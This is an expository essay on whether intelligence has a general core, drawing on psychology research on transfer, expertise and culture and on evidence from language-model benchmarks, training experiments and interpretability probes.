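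Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is a newer version of sampling theory. It divides mental processes into those that serve one domain, such as language, and "executive" processes that direct attention and that most tests require. A strength in one process can make up for a weakness in another within the same domain, but executive processes can't compensate for each other. Suppose a puzzle requires someone to ignore a misleading feature, which they manage 90 percent of the time, and to keep track of a half-finished result, which they manage 50 percent of the time. They solve the puzzle 45 percent of the time, and even if they always ignored the misleading feature, that would only rise to 50 percent. A few weak executive processes can therefore lower a person's scores on many different kinds of tests.

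*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) tests whether executive processes predict reasoning ability. It reanalyses data from 237 young adults who took four reasoning tests and twelve tests of executive processes. In one of the executive tests, people took 542 milliseconds on average to identify the ink colour of a neutral word, and 581 when the word named a different colour. The extra time reflects the effort of ignoring the word. General speed on the tasks correlated moderately with reasoning (between 0.17 and 0.36, with faster people reasoning better). The variance specific to executive processes had small and inconsistent correlations with reasoning, of 0.22 at most. This counts against process overlap theory but doesn't refute it, because the participants were mostly well educated and executive processes are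 hard to measure in isolation.

Better correlational data may never settle which of these theories is right. According to van der Maas and colleagues, a mutualism model in which all abilities strengthen each other equally predicts exactly the same correlations as a model with one general cause and equal loadings. An experiment is more likely to settle the question, because the theories can make different predictions about what happens to a person's other abilities when one improves.

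### Training one skill to improve another

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which practice at one task improves performance on a closely related one, from far transfer, in which the two tasks have little in common. Near transfer helps someone who can use a Samsung phone quickly learn to use an iPhone. Learning Latin would produce far transfer if it made children better at mathematics. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed in 1901 that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share, which would make far transfer rare. According to Sala (2017), many attempts at far transfer have failed, including one to improve children's reasoning by teaching them the programming language LOGO.

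*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability, which is equivalent to 7.5 IQ points. But chess might attract people who were already good at such tests. To check whether learning chess raises scores, researchers teach it to one group of children and compare them with a control group. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active control group does some other new activity so that it has the same excitement and expectation of getting better as the chess group.

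The measured benefits of training depended heavily on the choice of control group. Music lessons improved children's other cognitive and academic skills by 0.25 standard deviations compared with passive control groups, but by only 0.03 compared with active ones. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Working-memory training had a larger effect on other memory tasks, improving performance by 0.44 standard deviations even compared with active controls.

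*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala et al., 2019) then combined 14 meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) summarizes the results for far transfer. The table's last column includes only studies with active control groups and corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. All figures are in standard deviations.

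| Training | All studies, uncorrected | Active controls, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (adults) | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games (adults) | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music (children) | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess (children) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Exercise video games (older adults) | 0.15 | −0.02 |

Many researchers in the field still believe that some kinds of training work and others don't, because individual studies disagree. Gobet and Sala think the disagreement is almost entirely due to chance. They cite a textbook example in which a computer generated the results of 30 imaginary studies, each with a small sample of about 40 people, from a single true correlation of 0.33 between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer. The resulting correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56. They were significant in 83 percent of the studies of large organizations but only half of those of small ones,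 even though the size of the organization had no effect on the true correlation.

Researchers still disagree about whether music training improves abilities outside music. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed the data behind a later paper by Sala and Gobet and found a significant benefit. It attributes their null result partly to their leaving out near-transfer effects for the music groups but keeping them for the active control groups. The negative results have held up better in other areas. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* extends them to athletes who train their general perception or cognition in the hope of playing better.

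The theories of *g* predict different amounts of far transfer. If working-memory training improved all the elements that memory tests draw on equally, and reasoning tests shared 40 percent of those elements, as in Thomson's example, a gain of 0.44 in memory should raise reasoning by about 0.18. Sala and Gobet found a gain of 0.05 across all far-transfer outcomes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.15, which excludes 0.18. So either the training improves elements that are specific to memory tasks, such as tricks for grouping digits, or the shared elements are hard to train. Under mutualism, in the example with ten abilities, a lasting gain of 0.44 in one would eventually raise the others by about 0.07, but this might take years, and most training programmes are short. If *g* is a single general cause that practice can't change, there should be no far transfer. The experiments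 therefore rule out the idea that hard mental exercise of any kind strengthens the whole mind, but they are consistent with some version of each theory.

### Why school might be different

School seems to raise general ability, which brain training can't do. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* cites a meta-analysis of more than 600,000 people in which an extra year of education raised cognitive test scores by 1 to 5 IQ points. The estimates vary with the method. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives 5.23 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.06 for an extra year of basic education and 1.20 for an extra year of higher education. It questions whether higher education has any effect.

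Some evidence on basic schooling comes close to an experiment. Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised the length of compulsory schooling from seven to nine years. Areas made the change at different times, essentially at random. Norwegian men took an IQ test at 19 when they entered military service, so researchers could compare men from areas that had and hadn't made the change. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports their estimate of 3.7 IQ points per year of school, in a sample of more than 100,000. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or twice the uncorrected average for cognitive training.

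Schooling could raise IQ scores without raising general ability, because the tests sample vocabulary, arithmetic and careful reading of instructions, all of which schools teach. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory would explain the difference between school and chess by how widely their skills apply. Very few tasks outside chess involve forks and pins, but reading and arithmetic are useful in nearly every field an educated adult might want to learn. On this account, literacy gives people some of the benefits of a general core, though it is an acquired skill that most humans in history never had.

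### What experts know

Research on expertise helps explain why chess skill doesn't transfer. In experiments published in 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it from memory. A master could replace far more of the pieces than a weaker player if the position came from a real game, but this advantage disappeared when the pieces were scattered at random. Later researchers found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. Masters therefore rely largely on familiar patterns, not simply on better memories. According to Sala and Gobet, they know tens of thousands of "chunks", or meaningful groups of pieces, which are of little use for anything but chess.

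Practice can greatly improve a skill. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a student who could repeat about 7 random digits at the start of an experiment and 79 after more than 200 hours of training. The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who helped run that experiment, later argued that differences in expertise come largely from differences in "deliberate practice", structured activities designed to improve performance. If he was right, expertise depends very little on general ability.

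The same three researchers, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, had tested this claim six years earlier. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014) collected 88 studies with 11,135 participants and measured how closely accumulated practice tracked performance. In the results as later corrected, practice accounted for 14 percent of the variance in performance overall. The figure was 24 percent for games, 23 for music, 20 for sports, 5 for education and 1 for professions. Practice mattered most for predictable tasks, such as running, and least for unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency.

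Ericsson and Kyle Harwell kept only 14 of these 88 studies, rejecting the rest because they didn't meet Ericsson's criteria for deliberate practice. They found a correlation of 0.54 between practice and performance, then corrected it for measurement error because people remember their hours of practice imperfectly. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.60 for practice and 0.80 for performance, the corrected correlation is 0.54/√0.48, or 0.78, and practice accounts for 61 percent of the variance. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of reported practice hours at 0.70 to 0.80. If both reliabilities are 0.80, practice accounts for about 46 percent of the variance. *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* answers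 that Macnamara and Hambrick themselves co-authored an analysis in which variables related to practice accounted for more than half of the variance in chess players' peak ratings.

Both sides agree that nobody becomes an expert without training, but they must also explain why some people need much less of it than others. In a study of a chess club in Buenos Aires, the players who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. Part of that gap may come from misremembered hours, better teachers or an earlier start, but part may come from differences in how fast people learn. A general ability to learn could explain some of those differences, and so could a talent for chess in particular.

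### One learner, many skills

Weak far transfer is compatible with a core of general ability. People could have a general ability to learn that doesn't improve when they practice a particular task. If ordinary human brains contain such an ability, the trained group and the control group in a training experiment both have it, so comparing them won't reveal it.

The evidence for a general ability to learn is that the same person can learn chess at ten, Portuguese at twenty and tax law at thirty. This fits the suggestion, made in the discussion of Armstrong's post, that the closest thing to general intelligence is a module for acquiring skills, which then produces a patchwork of them. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to judge generality by how much a system can learn.

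But a patchwork could produce the same result. Perhaps people have separate machinery for learning words, shapes, sequences of movements and other people's motives, and they learn a new field by using whichever of these it requires. Tax law would then draw mostly on the machinery for language and social rules. In Thomson's model, even a new test draws on the same 1,000 elements as every other test. A large enough stock of elements can therefore handle a new task, provided the task breaks down into pieces that the elements fit. This leaves open what puts the pieces together, and a believer in a core might say that the core does this.

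Research on expertise raises a bigger problem for premise 3, which holds that a system with a core performs well far outside its training. Human experts generally don't. A chess grandmaster who has never studied medicine would need years of training to diagnose a heart condition. Human generality is mostly the ability to become competent at new things with enough instruction and practice. An AI system that stops learning when its developers release it could have all the expertise of a grandmaster and a doctor but lack this ability.

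### The Moon landing and accumulated culture

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Moon landing as an example of competence far beyond what natural selection trained humans to do. But the engineers who built the rockets had also studied physics and engineering for years and watched many earlier rockets explode, so the Moon landing was quite close to their own individual training.

The project was also the work of hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom understood only a small part of it. In that respect it resembled the firm of specialists that does well on every exam although none of its members could. The resemblance is incomplete because the project's specialists had learned different skills with much the same kind of brain. If two of them had been swapped at birth, the future metallurgist might have become a computer programmer.

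Human brains much like today's existed for tens of thousands of years before anyone reached the Moon. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023, as Hanson had before him, that culture explains both the delay and the sudden progress that followed. In most species, animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of that knowledge dies with them. The next generation inherits little besides genes, which natural selection changes very slowly. Humans got around this limit by teaching their children some of what they had learned.

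Pope roughly estimates how much difference this makes. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, the time evolution takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The estimate assumes that a brain update and a generation of natural selection are equally informative, and it doesn't account for most people learning the same things as their neighbours. But even if it is too high by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be about a hundred times faster.

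On this view, human abilities became so broad because the "training data" became broader. People kept extending what they could teach each other to new subjects, most systematically through science. Pope thinks individual brains became more capable gradually, as they grew and became more efficient, but that this hardly mattered until culture allowed the results to accumulate. He therefore denies that a small change in brain architecture suddenly made humans good at everything.

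The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who has gathered much of the evidence for the importance of culture, points to European explorers who became stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers were intelligent and motivated, but many starved because they didn't know which plants were edible or how to detoxify the poisonous ones. The local people had inherited methods that no individual had worked out, and they often couldn't explain why each step was necessary. If a general problem-solver in the brain were enough for competence in a new environment, the explorers should have done much better.

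One objection to Pope's argument is that something had to make cumulative culture possible. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but a chimpanzee raised among physicists wouldn't learn physics. Human brains must differ from chimpanzee brains in some way that matters, and the argument doesn't explain how. The difference might be fairly narrow, such as a talent for language or a habit of copying others faithfully even when their actions seem pointless. Faithful copying would be enough to pass on a recipe for removing poison.

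Copying would not be enough for rocketry. The first Moon landing required someone to understand Newton's laws well enough to apply them to a journey that no one had ever made. Defenders of the cultural explanation can answer that inventors mostly recombine what they have inherited, and that a large population will try many combinations. There is also a selection effect, since people teach the subjects that human brains turned out to be able to learn. Physics is on the curriculum partly because generations of teachers have rewritten it in notation and diagrams that suit those brains. But teachers could change only how physics was presented, and human brains were still able to learn enough of it to build rockets that worked.

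The most plausible reading of the evidence is that humans have an unusually broad ability to learn from one another, and that this ability became powerful only after knowledge had built up for a very long time. This supports part of premise 2, because people in every field use the same kind of brain. It doesn't show that the ability has a simple structure, and it gives little support to the idea that a system with this ability will quickly become good at everything.

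Pope argues that human progress was sudden because evolution had let an enormous amount of learning go to waste. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, he says, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than searching through millions of small ones and deleting what each has learned. He accepts that AI could still improve very quickly, by doing AI research or by seeking out new data for itself, but he expects such gains to be less abrupt and less general than the human ones.

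That expectation depends partly on what made human culture possible. If a broad ability to learn made it possible, and current AI systems lack that ability, then a system that acquired it could begin to accumulate knowledge as people did. It could also copy everything it learned to other machines, whereas Pope estimates that humans pass on one part in 10,000 of what they learn.

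## Correlated scores and uneven skills in language models

Language models' scores on different tasks are correlated, as people's are. A model that answers law questions better than another will probably also write better code and solve more arithmetic problems. But a single model's skills can be much more uneven than a person's usually are. It may prove new theorems while failing at a puzzle game that ordinary adults can finish. The correlation looks like evidence for a core of competence and the unevenness for a patchwork, but both have other possible explanations.

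### A general factor among models

Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to compare models. A table with one row per model and one column per benchmark has the same form as a psychologist's table of people and mental tests, so researchers can search it for a general factor in the same way.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, measured how scores on 12 tests correlated across 591 models. They took the scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies from an initial list of 3,862. The tests covered subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, law and history. All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance.

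Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. They had a median of 300 questions, and long tests contain less random error, which allows higher correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the tests involved images or spatial reasoning, so they may also have been more alike than the tests in a good human battery. Ilić and Gignac had expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, but beneath the general factor they found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning how much a model has learned.

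Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, which covers 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but they argue that three factors explain the scores better than one. They call these reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to answer questions and follow requests, was correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). If a single ability lay behind all the scores, instruction tuning shouldn't be linked to better scores on one skill and worse scores on another.

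Twenty-nine language models are very few for this kind of analysis, though. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of how well such models fit their data, below the usual minimum of 0.90. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement between one factor and three partly to tests that weren't diverse enough. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most of human ability, and AI may need a different set.

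Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, connected the general factor to computing power. They studied 77 models from 21 families, where a family is one developer's recipe in several sizes. Their method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then another sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all the scores and accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97 percent. Within a family $f$, a model's position $S$ on the first component follows a simple rule,

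$$S\approx\theta_f\log C+\nu_f$$

where $C$ is the computing power that went into training and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ are constants for the family. Ten times as much computing power therefore adds about the same amount to $S$ whether the model is small or large. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well the much stronger GPT-4 would do at complicated tasks with many steps. So the general component is useful for forecasting, whatever causes it.

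### One index and what it leaves out

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for a model's general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, which puts model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. Suppose old models have been tested only on an easy benchmark and new models only on a hard one. If a few models have been tested on both, their results show how much harder the second benchmark is, so researchers can compare the old models with the new. The index combines 41 benchmarks in this way, and Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for software engineering and mathematics.

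A single score summarizes a model's general ability fairly well because models rank in a similar order on most benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between the rankings on two benchmarks is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. We might expect a bigger difference if coding and mathematics were entirely separate skills.

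Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation that general capability leaves unexplained. In the data behind the index, the first principal component accounts for about half the variation, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates software or does office work, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the component is called "Claudiness". OpenAI's models are at the other end.

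Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence of limits on how far skills carry over. Anthropic concentrated on models that write software by themselves, and those models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics without a separate effort. The evidence is slight because the component is close to noise and Anthropic's priorities are a plausible but untested explanation.

### Scores can rise together without a shared mechanism

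Epoch AI's article on Claudiness describes two hypothetical worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers must improve each one separately, which they do because customers want them all. Epoch AI concludes that benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

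A small calculation shows how easily the contingent world produces a general factor. Suppose skill at law and skill at programming have nothing in common, but each score rises by $b$ = 10 points whenever a developer uses ten times as much computing power. Luck also moves each score independently, with a standard deviation of σ = 5 points. The correlation between the two scores is then

$$r=\frac{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\log_{10}C)}{b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\log_{10}C)+\sigma^2}$$

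If the models are spread evenly over a 10,000-fold range of computing power, the correlation is 0.84. The first principal component of ten unrelated skills of this kind would account for 86 percent of the variation, more than Ruan and colleagues found. If the models differ in computing power by at most a factor of ten, the correlation is only 0.25 and the component's share falls to 33 percent.

The calculation is the same whether the extra computing power strengthens one general mechanism or makes room for more separate tricks. The second possibility resembles Thomson's model of mental tests, in which a person with more of the elements does better at everything. Broader training data also raises scores together, because a larger collection of text contains more law, code and history. Training on it will raise all three scores even if nothing the model learns about one subject helps with the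 others.

The range of models matters in practice too. Some of Epoch AI's benchmarks have results for models from 2019 to 2025, and the oldest and newest of these would rank in the same order on almost any test. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to correct for this using 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation before the correction, and 77 percent after he subtracted from each score the value expected from the model's release date.

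So models from the same period also differ in general ability. This makes a shared cause of the correlated scores more likely, but that cause needn't be a shared mechanism, because two models released in the same month can differ greatly in computing power and data. Krakauer adds that developers also optimize their models for well-known benchmarks, while people who haven't studied for a test have had no comparable preparation.

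Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialize. On four benchmarks, the share of variation in scores that it explains fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released after September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, and the best models were close to full marks on some of these tests, so there was little variation left to explain. When he added models one at a time to a growing pool, the share never fell below 90 percent.

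He also finds signs of specialized abilities beneath the general one. With the first component removed from the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations are negative and the average of all 10 is −0.24, though much of this follows from the arithmetic. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must then be below it on another, and the correlations among five benchmarks will average about −0.25 even if the remaining differences are noise. The positive correlations between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and short programming problems (0.53) are more informative, and suggest at least a partial division between hard reasoning and routine procedures.

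### Jagged profiles

A system has a jagged profile when it is very strong at some tasks but weak at others that people find similar or easier. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured such a profile systematically. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. The tasks cover ten abilities, each worth 10 points.

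| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This table shows both facts about language models. Over two years, seven of the ten abilities improved by between 1 and 7 points, and the other three didn't improve. The largest gain was in on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without a method learned in advance. Ruthenis, who denied in 2023 that language models had any of this fluid intelligence, could still attribute the gain to more stored modules.

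The zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something from recent experience and retain it, matters more than its 10 points suggest. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects that equal weights let a system earn 9 points for speed while keeping nothing from one session to the next. Building up new skills through instruction and practice is the part of human ability that looks most like a core, and a system without lasting memory can't do it. Developers partly make up for this with software that lets a model keep notes and search its earlier work.

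More recent models are uneven too. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, reports a score of 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of a few dozen research-level mathematics problems. Astra scored 57.2 percent with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic fields. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 65.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam.

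The gap between Astra's two scores proves little, since one test may be harder than the other or contain more faulty questions. The reversal between the two models is better evidence, because no single ranking of general ability can put Astra ahead on one test and behind on the other. But Astra leads by only about four problems on FrontierMath, and OpenAI chose which results to publish.

Astra's results in computer security are much more lopsided. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5 percent. OpenAI worried that the models might have seen these vulnerabilities in training, so it built another version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra's score dropped to 39.0 percent and Sol's to 5.5 percent.

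One would expect this if much of the earlier success depended on familiar cases, although the new vulnerabilities may also have been harder to exploit. Astra had some skill beyond what it could have memorized, since it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the test. It also did seven times as well as Sol on the new cases, but only 1.3 times as well on the old ones.

### When the test is part of the problem

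Some measured unevenness comes from the way researchers run the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games by ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded. The games have no instructions, so a player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

Sol's scores on these games were so low that they puzzled its developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. The low scores were partly due to the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can keep from one step to the next. Sol's score tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

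ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 percent in the second, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at full effort in the standard one.

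Much of what Astra lacked under the standard harness was a good way to remember its own work, but a researcher who saw only that result might conclude that it reasons poorly about unfamiliar situations. ARC Prize still defends the standard harness because it treats every developer's model alike and supplies all the information needed to win. It thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. Both results are useful, but they measure different abilities.

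Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. If more ability never lowers a score, one number for ability can't describe both groups, because whoever had the higher number would do at least as well on both kinds of test.

For this reason, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) describes models and groups of humans with four numbers instead. It names them after the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and legacy question-answering. In late August 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the best models were above every group of humans, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. They were roughly level with skilled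 generalists on agentic capabilities. They had probably passed the average person on fluid intelligence, but not the experts.

Four dimensions predicted held-out scores far better than one. But only 6 percent of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contained a score, and the calculation gave no stable answer until the Policy Lab added assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as generalists at every skill. Even then, 4 of its 10 runs placed the human groups differently. The exact number of dimensions is therefore uncertain, though the reversal between people and models is clear from the raw scores.

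People have the jagged profile when tasks are ranked by how difficult models find them, because people easily solve intricate visual puzzles but fail to recall chemistry. Neither this ranking nor one based on what people find difficult is more correct than the other.

### Training on mathematics and testing on everything else

Correlations between finished models can't distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, but an experiment might. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems, then tested it on other subjects. They compared two training methods on the same problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

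The table gives some of the scores in percent. The imitation scores come from the version in which the larger model wrote out its reasoning at length.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
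| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics by about the same amount. But imitation made it worse at programming, conversation and following instructions, while reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 models by other developers, where the training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or design.

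They summarize the results with a transferability index,

$$\mathrm{TI}=100\times\frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

where a relative gain is the improvement divided by the original score. With reinforcement learning, the index is about 80 for other tests of reasoning and 29 for tests that need little reasoning. These figures make the transfer look broader than it was. The planning score started at 10.7 percent, so its relative gain was over 500 percent, and it supplies nearly nine-tenths of the total gain among the reasoning tests. The conversation score does the same in the other group. Perhaps the original model, which had no training in following instructions, often failed to answer in the form the tests required. Imitation raised the planning score slightly more than reinforcement learning did, which fits this explanation.

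The remaining gains are less dramatic but more believable. The model improved by 15 points in science and 11 in programming, both of which often require calculation or careful steps. It gained about 3 points on medical questions and less than 1 on following instructions. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of shared elements predicts that transfer will shrink in this way as tasks become less like mathematics. Still, an 11-point gain in programming from mathematics problems alone is notable, because practice in chess or memory tasks barely improves people's other abilities.

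The model may not have learned anything new about science or programming. It had already been trained on a great deal of text about both, and this training may have taught it to use that knowledge more carefully. Huan and colleagues compared the words that the trained models favoured with those of the original. Reinforcement learning mostly affected logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas imitation also affected many words irrelevant to the task. A habit of continuing to reason and challenging the previous step would be useful in many subjects. It would be a shared method, but a rather limited one, and most of the knowledge it works on would still come from elsewhere.

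### Possible explanations of unevenness

A system with no core would improve only at what its developers trained it to do. The damage from imitation learning and the drop on recent software vulnerabilities both fit this picture. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence for it than Claudiness is. Building separate practice environments for each industry would seem wasteful if one skill readily improved the others. But developers might buy specialized data even if skills transferred very well, because direct practice usually works better still. The transfer from mathematics to programming counts against a complete patchwork. So does the early history of language models, when training on ordinary web text produced systems that beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

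Perhaps models instead have a weak core and very uneven training. A person with ordinary reasoning ability who had read a million pages of mathematics and never seen a film would also have a strange profile of skills. This hypothesis would explain why scores correlate, why reinforcement learning transfers and why particular gaps remain, but it could explain almost any other profile too, since one can always say that the core was too weak or the training too uneven. To test it, researchers would need to know what a model had practised and predict its weak points in advance, but developers rarely publish their training data.

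Some of the strangest gaps arise from judging models by what people find difficult. Evolution and childhood prepared people to recognize objects and follow a story, so the human order of difficulty reflects human training. This explains why people and models show opposite strengths on science questions and abstract puzzles. The harness explains much of the shortfall on ARC-AGI-3. But neither the human standard nor the harness explains why two models swap ranks between mathematics and a general exam, or why security scores fall so far on recent cases.

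I think the evidence best fits a modest shared ability to reason in steps, plus an enormous amount of separately learned material. This gives premise 3 of the asymmetry argument some support, because training in one field improves performance in others. But the measured improvements are mostly in neighbouring fields, and the premise requires systems to do well far outside their training.

### Gaps that close quickly

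Many gaps have not lasted long. Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7 percent under the same conditions. (The more widely reported jump from 7.8 to 99.9 percent compares two different harnesses, as TNW explains.) On a test of reading printed music, Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 and Astra scored 0.84. These improvements came within months, so Sol's failures were not a permanent limit of language models.

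ARC Prize had also wrongly predicted that even a successful AI would need far more trial and error than people do. In the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. It also invented a compact notation for each game's rules and used it to plan its moves. Learning an unfamiliar game from so little experience is among the best evidence that current models can handle new situations. But ARC Prize doesn't regard it as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most real-world problems.

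The scores alone don't show whether Astra closed the gap on the games because it improved at learning in general or because its training included many similar games. OpenAI says that it gave Astra targeted training for professional work, so at least some of the model's progress came from direct practice. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing models once they all score near the top. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles, Astra and four other recent models all score between 97.5 and 98.5 percent, but their abilities could still differ widely on harder puzzles.

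New gaps also keep appearing, partly because a benchmark attracts more attention if the best models do badly on it. Their continued appearance is therefore weak evidence that models remain as uneven as ever.

Epoch AI suggests a better test would be to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and see whether scores on it rise with general capability. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what would be unusual for it. Even in the contingent world, developers could keep raising every score as long as they had the money, data and computing power to work on each skill. Models would keep becoming more broadly competent, but without any particular advantage in the situations that matter for premise 3, which are those nobody had thought to include in training.

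## Shared mechanisms and separate heuristics inside trained networks

Benchmark scores can't show whether many of a model's skills share one mechanism or each skill has its own, so researchers must study what happens inside the network. So far they have found representations of the world that many skills share, but much less evidence of a shared planner.

### Probes and interventions

A language model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its layers adjust one after another. The simplest way to find out what information the activations contain is to train a probe, a small formula that predicts some fact from them. If a probe can predict a city's latitude from the activations, they contain information about geography.

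But the network may not use the information a probe finds. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let them write the second. In the larger models, a probe predicted the last word of the second line much better from the activations at the line break than from those one token later. This looks like a plan, because the model hadn't yet written any of the second line.

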